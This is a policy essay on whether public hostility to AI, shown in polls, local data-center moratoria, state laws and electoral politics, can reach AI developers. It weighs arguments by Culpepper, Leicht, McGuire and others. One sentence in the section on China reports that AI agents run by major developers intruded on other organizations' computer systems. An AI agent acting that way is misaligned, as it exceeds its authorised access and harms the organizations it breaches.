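# Does Public Hostility to AI Matter? Evidence on Whether Political Backlash Can Reach AI Developers

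## What the dispute is about and how politics reaches AI developers

In the United States and several other countries, surveys find that more people view artificial intelligence (AI) negatively than positively. Meanwhile, more people have started using AI, and companies have spent increasing amounts on building it. Politicians, commentators and the companies themselves disagree about whether this hostility can affect AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train and sell advanced AI models.

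The dispute covers two questions. The first is whether hostile opinion changes how fast, where and in what form companies build AI and people use it. The second is whether it harms developers. The answers can differ. If residents block a data center (a building full of servers used to train and run AI models) in one county and it is built in the next, the developer loses months and money, but the world ends up with about as much AI as before. A law on how chatbots treat children might change a product considerably but cost its maker little.

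An opinion piece in The Manila Times (2026) pointed out that AI developers still need business and government customers, permits for data centers, and more users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* laid out the sequence that AI executives and Republican politicians fear: voters revolt against data centers, politicians of both parties follow them, construction slows, developers run short of computing power, and investors begin to doubt the spending. Each step needs its own evidence, because voters' dislike of data centers does not show that investors will leave.

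One view is that developers can disregard the hostility because they deploy AI faster than governments act. Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect* raised a version of this as a possibility, suggesting that AI might make enough money to keep politicians happy and in office, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

The opposing view is that unaddressed distrust eventually leads to badly made policy. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expects pressure to build until a crisis produces a hasty reaction that is too weak to protect Americans but would still ruin the country's competitiveness.

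### Attitude, policy preference, salience and action

Much of the confusion comes from using "opposition" for four different things. A negative attitude is a belief or feeling that AI is bad or will do more harm than good. A policy preference is a view about what government should do, such as regulate AI more strictly. Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others when they vote or act. Political action includes voting a certain way because of AI, speaking at a zoning hearing, signing a petition, and suing. "Backlash" properly refers only to organized or electoral opposition, so a negative answer in a poll is not by itself backlash.

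One person can combine these in almost any way. A nurse might distrust AI, want Congress to regulate it, use a chatbot every evening and vote entirely on the cost of rent. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of survey research, that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. For example, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans' use of AI rose while their views of it worsened.

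People can view AI favorably and still want more regulation. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg survey in which 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Persuading everyone of AI's benefits would therefore not eliminate the demand for regulation.

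Wanting regulation is also different from trusting the regulator. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 surveys in which 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate their own industry, and 63% of the American public thought government regulators understood new technologies too poorly to regulate them well. The figures are old, but they show why legislators can learn little from broad support for "regulation" about which law people would accept or who they would want to enforce it.

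A common reason for doubting that any of this reaches policy is that voters give AI little weight. McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, but concedes that it does not appear on Gallup's latest list of the issues most important to voters. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported a Republican pollster's finding that AI accounted for 1% of what drove people's votes. Yet opponents of data center development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests on the subject in that election.

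These results are compatible. People voting for governor consider AI along with prices, crime and other issues, so an issue of low salience has little effect on the result. A ballot measure about a data center covers little else, and a voter who has already turned up needs to care only slightly to mark the box. How much salience matters depends on which decision people get to make, and American government lets them make many different kinds.

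### How the United States divides the power to decide

Federal, state and local governments all have some power over developers. Local governments are in the weakest legal position because their powers come from the state, which can take them back. West Virginia did this in 2025 with a law that blocks local ordinances from limiting "high impact" data center projects in any way. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* reports few such laws so far.

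Preemption occurs when a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. It is based on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law the supreme law of the land. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that a federal statute or regulation can preempt state law through explicit language or by implication. Preemption appeals to developers because one act of Congress could override many state laws at once.

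How much preemption would help AI developers depends on what it covers. The White House's framework for a national AI standard would leave zoning and government purchasing to the states, according to City Journal, so a developer could escape a state's AI law and still lose in front of a county planning board. But the administration can also put pressure on states through funding. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), citing an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that this part of the order contains no exemption for data center laws.

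A moratorium is a temporary legal halt, and the proposals differ in what they would halt. Some people propose a moratorium on AI development itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national one on data center construction. But in 2025 Congress also considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which would have freed developers from restrictions. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) counted it among the industry's political gains.

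Only local governments have adopted moratoria on data center construction in large numbers, at least one hundred by a count that Columbia Law School cites. A local government must nearly always show that it needs the time to study the effects or rewrite its rules, and it must set an end date, often no more than a year away. Ypsilanti, Michigan, set a moratorium of 60 days, while Harvey County, Kansas, set one of almost three years. States also differ on whether a town may adopt a moratorium at all. Pennsylvania's supreme court has held that the power to pass a zoning ordinance does not necessarily include the power to suspend one.

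Developers also influence government, and super PACs are one of the main ways they do it. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. In August 2025, a political network called Leading the Future started work with roughly $100 million in promised funding. Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, is among its donors, as are some investors from Silicon Valley. Its affiliated groups supported candidates of both parties.

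### Where government can touch a developer, and how fast

Politics reaches AI developers most directly through land use. Siting a data center is typically a state and local matter, although federal permits may apply to its energy supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Even within one state, authority is divided among many bodies. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) lists local land authorities, building and fire officials, the utility commission, and separate state divisions for air, water rights, water quality and drinking water. Several of these are involved only for certain designs.

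Public opinion is most likely to matter where a developer needs the rules changed. In Utah, a project that fits the existing zoning goes through administrative review, generally without a hearing. If a project needs rezoning, the local government must decide, and the planning commission must hold a public hearing first. Developers in Indianapolis have used both routes, and Mirror Indy notes that only one takes the project before elected councilors. Two equally unpopular data centers can therefore face quite different political risks, depending on what the zoning already allowed.

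The process is slow even when nobody objects. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) puts rezoning in Maryland at 12 to 24 months, the preliminary plan at 12 to 18 and the site plan at 6 to 9. One after another, those stages alone would take two and a half to just over four years. Some reviews overlap, at least in Utah, but a contested air permit there can add more time.

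Politics can also reach AI developers through electricity regulation. State utility commissions set the rates that investor-owned utilities charge. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in some. A commission examines a utility's costs in a proceeding called a rate case, which generally takes 8 to 12 months, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). Georgia's commission must decide within six months, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *How Does the Commission Decide a Rate Case?* The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission generally has ten months and can extend the deadline.

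Anger about household bills can reach a developer this way if the state makes large users pay more for electricity. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* lists higher or specialized rates for data centers among the main regulatory trends. States share authority over electricity with a federal commission, which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power. Large data centers are raising questions about where the commission's authority ends, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*.

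State legislatures can regulate the models and products as well as the buildings. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new AI laws across more than half the states by July 1. Most legislatures had finished for the year by then, and four, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years (Ballotpedia, *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*). A legislative response to a scandal in August will therefore often have to wait for the next regular session, unless someone calls a special one.

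A governor can move much faster. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that immediately imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, for up to a year. The order pauses the state's review of incomplete permit applications for centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*.

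Federal law has the widest reach, but a bill needs to pass both houses of Congress and normally needs the president's signature, and it can stall for years. A president can issue an executive order in a day, but it directs federal agencies and cannot by itself strike down state laws.

Courts can help either side. Residents of Twiggs County, Georgia, sued to overturn a data center's rezoning, arguing that the county had broken its own ordinances, Government Technology reported. In Lordstown, Ohio, the developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data center is suing, claiming that the village enacted a ban after the company had filed its plan under the existing rules, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. Judges are supposed to apply the law whatever the majority thinks, so public opinion reaches them mainly through the statutes that legislators pass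 and the people who decide to sue.

Public purchasing is the last way politics can reach AI developers. Agencies at every level of government decide which software to buy, within budgets and conditions set by legislatures, and the timing depends on the contract. If an agency refuses to buy, the developer loses revenue but can still sell to everyone else.

This list covers the United States. In countries where a national ministry decides on sites and power prices, a hostile town has fewer ways to intervene, but a hostile national majority might need to win only once.

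### What would count as evidence

If developers can safely ignore the public, construction and use should grow about as fast in hostile places as in friendly ones, or projects that one county rejects should move elsewhere without much delay. Popular bills should fail, or pass in a form that changes little. Politicians who side with the industry should mostly keep their seats.

The warning about a later reckoning requires different evidence: delays large enough to show up in national computing capacity or developers' costs, laws that follow shifts in opinion, and companies that change their plans because of public anger. It also requires evidence that the resulting policy is bad because it came late. A well-designed law that Congress passed under public pressure would count against both positions.

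Some striking events are weaker evidence than they look. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) noted that the state had not been a destination for the biggest data centers before the moratorium. The order may therefore hold back little construction. The Regulatory Review cites an estimate that local opposition "blocked or delayed" $156 billion of data center development in 2025, but that total combines projects that will never be built with those that will only be late. A quiet 2026 also could not refute McGuire's prediction, which is about 2028.

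Polls mostly measure attitudes and policy preferences, so they cannot by themselves settle a dispute about what happens afterwards. Dreksler, Law and colleagues found that the vast majority of questions in a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI ask what people know or believe, and far fewer ask about feelings or behavior. Answers also vary with the wording, the sample and the date. Testing responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes when opinion changes, requires asking the same question over many years and comparing the answers with what governments did. In 2025 Dreksler, Clare and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI.

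## The reasoning for and against ignoring a hostile public

Few people openly advise AI developers to ignore the public. Observers mostly infer the reasoning from how technology executives behave. Michelle Goldberg, a New York Times columnist quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, takes technology billionaires' open talk of mass job losses as a sign that they do not feel "constrained by public sentiment". Written out as premises, the case for ignoring hostility runs like this:

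1. Companies deploy AI faster than governments make laws about it.
2. Few people decide their vote on AI, so politicians lose little by disappointing them.
3. When voters are not paying attention, organized and well-funded interests usually get the rules they want.
4. Rivalry with China makes the national government unwilling to slow its own companies down.
5. Once people and businesses depend on AI for their work, no government can easily take it away.

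Slow lawmaking, inattentive voters, money and China are mostly reasons to expect little restraint now. Dependence on AI is the main reason to think restraint will not come later either. Without that dependence, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that developers have some time before any restraint comes.

### Speed and attention

Lawmaking is also slow outside the United States. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that Britain's AI bill has stalled and that European Union lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down the main provisions of their AI Act. McGuire's essay on the coming backlash cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models doubled about every four months from 2024. At that rate, capabilities would double three times while a legislature spent a year on a bill about today's models. Rules about electricity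 rates or liability for harm would become outdated more slowly.

Motivation explains part of the delay. Stone (2024), in *The Public Doesn’t Care About Your Tech Policy, And That’s A Problem*, described conversations with nearly 100 politicians in California, Britain, Brussels and elsewhere, who broadly agreed that AI needed more transparency and accountability but often hesitated to act without clear signs of public pressure. Meanwhile, Stone wrote, "industry leaders are moving swiftly to shape the future on their terms." If that is right, legislatures would move faster under pressure from voters, so the speed premise depends partly on the attention premise.

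Voters were not pressing the issue when Stone wrote, and fewer than 0.5% of Americans named the effects of new technology as the country's most important problem. Two years later, an AP-NORC survey reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) still put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. But the trend in concern about AI may matter more than its current ranking. *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026), written in April 2026, said that AI was rising in salience faster than any other issue among US voters. Both observations can be true, because an issue can grow very fast from such a low base and still remain small for years.

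Politicians' silence before the midterms is also hard to interpret. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, reported that neither party was willing to exploit the widespread mistrust of AI companies and, as the title suggests, attributed this to fear of the industry. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI politics, thought many politicians were hiding because they did not yet know which way opinion was moving or what to ask for. In an August 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he expected them to study the results, see where people had cared, and enter 2027 convinced that they had to do something. The silence is nearly over if Leicht is right, but fear could prolong it for as long as the industry's money lasts.

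### Quiet politics

The premise about money has the best academic support. It draws on the work of Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist now at Oxford, who studied how four countries made rules on corporate governance, including company takeovers. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog post summarizing the findings, business elites generally got the rules they preferred because few voters were watching, a condition Culpepper calls "quiet politics". In "noisy politics", large numbers of voters follow an issue for a sustained period, which gives parties an electoral reason to respond. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2012) wrote that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

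Companies can influence policy without bribing anyone. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper explains that governments hand obscure questions to committees of experts, many of whom are company managers or people the companies appointed. Politicians defer to these committees because the subject is technical and nobody is objecting. Voters have limited attention, so they can discipline politicians on a few issues but not on everything that matters for running an economy.

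Much AI policy looks like this. Stone counted 158 organizations lobbying Congress on AI in 2022 and 462 in 2024. Industry took part in 86% of the high-level meetings on AI that European Commission officials held in 2023.

But Culpepper's finding is conditional, so it is a poor reason to ignore the public. A developer who believed it would watch public attention closely and try to keep it away from AI. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes a study by the political scientist Mark Smith of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. According to the journal, this is because the issues that can unite business as a whole are often the ones voters notice.

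Political spending meant to protect AI developers from public attention can also attract more of it. In Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), a podcast interview, Culpepper said that people were noticing the super PACs that attack candidates who favor stricter AI rules, even if AI was not their main concern. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, from the investment firm Tusk Ventures, advises AI companies to assume that donations and attack ads will not be nearly enough, and calls today's regulatory environment "probably the most permissive it will ever be".

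Companies can still win noisy fights. Swiss business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but they defeated a proposed inheritance tax after uniting against it and arguing that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. Companies also have power because governments depend on their investment, which political scientists call structural power. Culpepper's 2021 article describes how Irish governments of different parties accommodated Silicon Valley firms for decades because the country's growth relied on them.

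AI developers might expect the same protection, since McGuire calls AI the driving force behind the US economy. Hungary's experience gives them reason not to count on it. After the financial crisis, its government kept its bargains with German carmakers, which were central to the country's growth, but imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, which the public resented. American AI developers may be both central to growth and resented, and the Hungarian case doesn't show how a government would treat an industry in that position.

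### China and dependence

By September 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organizations' computer systems, and industry leaders including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a more moderate pace of development. The argument about China still prevailed. The administration rejected a slowdown, and President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

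A commenter on the forum post *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* compared halting AI to halting the Manhattan Project, with a profit motive added to the military one. In the commenter's reading of history, "public disapproval doesn't necessarily stop governments or corporations" if the incentive is large enough.

This is a good argument against expecting a national halt. It is a much weaker argument against expecting a law on chatbots for children or a higher electricity rate for data centers, since neither obviously helps China. A county board deciding on a rezoning has little reason to consider China. McGuire wants the United States to maximize its lead but still calls near-zero federal regulation "politically unsustainable".

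Aziz's *On the New Luddism* comes closest to accepting both the premise and the conclusion of the argument from dependence. Aziz grants that anger at data centers, AI and robots may keep rising, but thinks "technology is very hard to stop" and that powerful companies will not give up their advances. Some people add that the public shows what it really wants by using AI, whatever it tells pollsters.

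Leicht gave ChinaTalk the most concrete version of the argument for ignoring a hostile public, though he rejects that advice. In his example, a state that reserves legal work for human lawyers would have to stop chatbots from giving legal advice under a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice, stop users from finding prompts that extract the same information, and then deal with open-source models that anyone can run. "At some level of abundance, it's simply not going to work," Leicht said.

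That protects the use of AI better than it protects any particular developer. If a law drives people from a company's chatbot to an open model on their own computers, they still have AI, but the company has lost them as customers. Governments can also tax a product, make its seller liable for harm or restrict the next version without withdrawing what people already use. So although the premise is a strong argument against the hope of abolishing AI, it gives a company little reason to feel secure about its profits.

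### How hostility could catch up with developers

Darrell West, writing for Brookings in May 2025, described a reform cycle that has followed many new technologies. Advocates promote the benefits, as they did with cars, television and the internet. As problems accumulate, people document and publicize them, the public demands intervention, and policymakers introduce oversight. Distrust also slows adoption before any law passes. West thought executives were misjudging where they stood in the cycle. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and told it two years later that none was needed.

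West gives no timetable, so the account is hard to refute. The threat it describes is also milder than it first appears, because West expects policymakers to respond with rules "based on documented evidence". A developer that ignored the public would end up with roughly the regulation it should have had anyway, only later, and many companies would accept that. The threat would be more serious if late rules were worse than early ones would have been, but West does not argue that they would be.

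Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals can turn public discontent into action. In their account, the public already wants more regulation of large companies, but immigration, taxes and other issues take priority. A scandal focuses attention on regulation and gives people who have promoted a particular reform for years a chance to pass it. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, apply this idea of a "focusing event" to the regulation of large technology companies.

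Their main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. According to the British magazine Prospect, the proposal had nearly failed when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that US intelligence had been accessing ordinary people's data with technology firms' complicity. Its sponsor then presented it as Europe's response. The following March, only ten members of the European Parliament voted against it.

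If reform happens this way, polls taken before a scandal will be little help in predicting what follows it. Low salience in 2026 could be followed by either lasting indifference or a large reaction to an event such as an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, one of the triggers Culpepper mentions.

Some people who want AI development slowed argue that public hostility can have effects even without a scandal or a majority that votes on AI. One of the three mechanisms they describe is permission, meaning that hostility makes it easier for people to act against an industry. In the early twentieth century, American journalists found eager readers for exposés of the great industrial trusts. The exposés made the public angrier, which gave Theodore Roosevelt more room to act against the trusts. Similarly, an AI company employee considering leaking a document might be more willing to do it if the public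 seems likely to be grateful.

Another mechanism is corporate lip service. Companies profess whatever values are popular, and activists, investors and regulators then hold them to their words. ExxonMobil published climate risk reports in 2018 after years of resistance and sustained pressure from investors. One objection is that such gestures absorb public anger without changing the business. Defenders of this pressure answer that without it, companies would not have made even superficial changes.

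The last mechanism is friction from small measures. San Francisco and Boston banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, and a state attorney general can open an investigation to win easy credit with voters. Many of these measures fail, but after a bill fails, a company still knows that someone else may try, so it might spend more on safety, or at least on public relations. On this view, opposition is much better at stopping things than at designing them, which makes it useful to anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an earlier essay, goes further and treats moral stigma as a stronger brake than regulation.

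Friction consists of small costs with no single date or headline figure, so it is easy to miss or exaggerate. It matters to the dispute only if those costs add up to an amount that a company with billions to spend would notice.

### Leicht's case for keeping AI out of the spotlight

Leicht's *Seductive Salience* gives the fullest defense of the prediction that late policy will be bad policy. It starts from the claim that AI's effects are hard to see. Benefits such as higher productivity or faster drug discovery are spread thinly, and few people will credit AI for them. Harms such as a round of layoffs are local and make good stories. Some of the risks Leicht considers gravest, including the misuse of AI in biology, may give no clear warning. Leicht concludes that voters will learn that AI is important without learning much about what it is doing.

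Politicians then attach AI to causes they already have. Leicht's examples include Bernie Sanders, who has long campaigned against corporate power, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, an established critic of big technology companies. An AI bill's fate then depends on whether voters accept the connection and how they feel about the underlying grievance. A rise in consumer prices could help the bill more than anything an AI model does. Leicht calls the result high-volatility policy. Sun likewise expects most people who regulate or protest AI from now on to care mainly about how it affects their existing beliefs and agendas.

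Volatility is tolerable where a roughly correct law is good enough. Leicht thinks salience is necessary for a change as large as redistributing income to displaced workers. Salience also works well for blocking proposals. Opponents of the proposed moratoria on state AI laws ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. They only had to share a dislike of the proposals, and they agree much less on what should happen instead.

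Leicht thinks safety rules for the most advanced models are different because a rule that is nearly right can be worse than no rule. For example, a heavy-handed law on releasing models might lead companies to keep their strongest systems for internal use, where the public has less influence over them.

Leicht argues that many advocates of regulation would accept a technical compromise, but warns that if companies seem to oppose every one, those advocates will have a reason to escalate their campaign and ally with populists who do not mind wrecking the industry. The companies would gain a few months without rules but then face "much worse regulation later on". Some executives may already see the appeal of settled rules. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported complaints that the administration's improvised controls on AI companies were worse than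 anything President Biden had proposed. Judging whether laws passed under pressure are badly aimed requires examining the laws themselves.

Leicht and the advocates of the three mechanisms agree that AI is unpopular, that few voters yet give it much weight, and that public pressure is an imprecise tool. But Leicht wants to keep the issue's salience low while legislators work, and the advocates want to raise it, by talking about job loss and surveillance more than extinction. They disagree because they expect different effects from an imprecise law. If almost anything that slows AI makes the world safer, imprecision does little harm. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* even treats it as an advantage, since blunt measures take less skill than precise ones. Leicht concedes that people who think catastrophe very likely may reasonably prefer to gamble on public pressure.

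Leicht's strategy invites an obvious democratic objection. Most Americans are wary of AI, and Leicht proposes that experts, companies and legislators settle important questions before the public takes an interest. Leicht admits to being troubled by this, but replies that elected representatives have some right to attempt a solution during their term, which Leicht compares to tidying a room "before the sovereign comes to check in on us". Voters can then judge the record.

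That answers the charge that the public never gets a say, but it does less to answer Culpepper, whose research suggests that business has the most disproportionate influence in the quiet conditions Leicht recommends. Leicht responds that AI is not another case of "scrappy NGOs" fighting big tobacco, because the groups that favor regulation are well funded and have allies in Washington. Culpepper doubts the general hope for technocratic precision. He told Democracy Paradox that when governments hold out for ideal policy, the side with the most money gets its own idea of what is ideal. The two disagree about which groups take part in policymaking and how strong those groups are, which researchers could study by comparing the drafts of AI bills with the positions of the groups that lobbied on them.

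### What a concession is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might reject Leicht's advice even if it accepts his account of politics. Suppose the developer would lose 2 units of value by making a concession now, such as supporting a moderate safety law, and 30 units if a harsh law passed later. The concession would lower the probability of the harsh law from 0.3 to 0.2.

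The developer's expected loss from the harsh law falls from 0.3 × 30 = 9 to 0.2 × 30 = 6. The developer gives up 2 by making the concession, so it has a net gain of 1.

Now suppose the developer gives later costs only half their weight, because it expects AI to have changed everything by the time they arrive. The saving is then worth only 1.5 to the developer, and the concession is no longer worth making. It is worth making only if the developer gives later costs more than two thirds of their full weight. Two executives who agree about every political fact in the example could therefore still disagree about what to do, because they weight later costs differently.

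Some developers may think this way. Culpepper describes a view among AI company leaders that they must be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and that no regulation should limit them on the way. McGuire calculates that at the current rate the best models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election, and expects the disruption to produce a backlash. But a developer who believes the same forecast might care less about a law passed in 2029.

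The figure of 30 also assumes that the harsh law lasts. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) argues that governments get more than one chance to regulate AI, because people can change rules as they learn more. Culpepper similarly expects governments to over-regulate after a scandal and then gradually retreat. The podcast's host, Justin Kempf, objected that governments often add new rules on top of bad ones. If legislators repaired the law early enough to halve its cost to 15, the saving would again be 1.5 and the concession would not be worth making.

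At full weight, the concession must also lower the probability of the harsh law by at least 2/30, or about seven percentage points, and nobody can measure such a change. Some concessions might do nothing, and if critics took one as a sign of weakness, it could encourage them to ask for more.

Concessions also face a free-rider problem, because one firm pays for a concession and every firm benefits from the calmer politics. Suppose that five similar developers must each pay 2 to bring the probability down from 0.3 to 0.2, and that each contributes a fifth of the reduction. If all five concede, each saves 3 in expected losses and comes out ahead by 1. But a developer's own concession saves it only 0.6, so it is better off by 1.4 if it doesn't concede, whatever the other four do. If all of them reason this way, none concedes, and each misses out on the gain of 1.

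A firm can still do better by conceding if the concession brings it a private advantage. In the example, that advantage would have to be worth more than 1.4. Tusk Ventures describes one such advantage when it advises companies to promote standards that their own product meets and, ideally, no competitor's does. The public might then get its regulation early, but in a form that one company chose to keep competitors out.

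Waiting makes it harder for companies to cooperate. Culpepper's 2021 article cites research on British banks after the financial crisis, which found that once it was clear the government would impose tough structural reforms, the large banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought over its own problems. AI developers that cannot agree on a joint concession while the issue gets little political attention are unlikely to find it easier once politicians have begun to play them off against each other.

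### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much say the public should have and how much risk is acceptable. The rest depends on factual claims:

- **How long voters will give AI little weight.** Leicht expects serious pressure in 2027 and McGuire expects AI to dominate the 2028 election. The case for ignoring the public needs them to be wrong, or needs AI to be out of reach by then.
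- **Whether money still wins once voters are watching.** Smith's study of the Chamber of Commerce suggests that it usually does not. Developers may be better protected than most lobbies if the government thinks the economy depends on them.
- **Whether small obstacles add up.** Investigations, failed bills and city bans might slow AI noticeably or be no more than a nuisance.
- **Whether dependence on AI protects the companies that sell it.** People could keep using AI while governments tax its makers heavily or customers move to open models.
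- **Whether laws made late and in anger are worse than laws made early and quietly, and how often legislators repair them.** West and Culpepper are fairly relaxed about this. Leicht and McGuire are not.
- **Whether concessions reduce the demand for harsh laws.** Leicht's advice to industry depends on it, though people who like AI can still want it regulated.

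## What polls and usage figures show

More Americans view AI negatively than positively. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 for the website Our World in Data. The pollsters and questions varied, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Quinnipiac dialed random phone numbers. The other four surveys used online panels whose organizers recruited members at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Many polls on AI use opt-in panels, which anyone can join and which can give very inaccurate results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

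| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expected AI to do more harm, 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer, and more chose the negative one |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More negative answers than positive ones |
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% both equally |
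| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 57% thought AI bad for society, 42% good |

Even the 15-point gap in the Ipsos poll is far too large to be sampling error. Strong feelings about AI are also mostly negative. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

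### Who has become more worried

Pew has asked about AI in daily life every year since 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the whole series:

| Year | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
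| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

The comparison with 2021 is slightly inexact because that year Pew introduced the question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew still reports the answers as one trend.

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. The overall figure has barely moved since then, although AI has become much more capable and prominent. This pattern does not fit the claim that public hostility is growing steadily.

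The overall share has stayed flat, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. They used to be the least worried group by a wide margin, and the share who were mainly excited has fallen from a quarter in 2021 to 11% now. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. In the Ipsos poll, which asked a different question, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

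The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, but the public as a whole has not become more worried about AI in general. A politician attacking an opponent over AI might find fear of job losses more useful than general worry.

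Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, who were the more worried party when Pew began asking. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties have also switched on regulation, with Democrats now less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Republicans control the White House, so this gap in confidence may reflect who would do the regulating more than any view of AI, and it could reverse if the presidency changes hands.

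The gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI depends on the question. It was only seven points when Pew asked about concern. In the Ipsos poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, a gap of 16 points. The gap was 24 points in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks were very serious, though YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

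Neither party has yet turned public hostility to AI into an advantage. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. Later that month, a survey by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39%, the largest group, thought neither party could do a good job. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI.

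### What people want done

AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too quickly, by 76% to 54%.

About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and as many said the same of protecting American workers. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on either goal, or on promoting technological innovation, which could conflict with both. Respondents could call everything on the list important, so the answers don't show what they would give up to keep AI under control.

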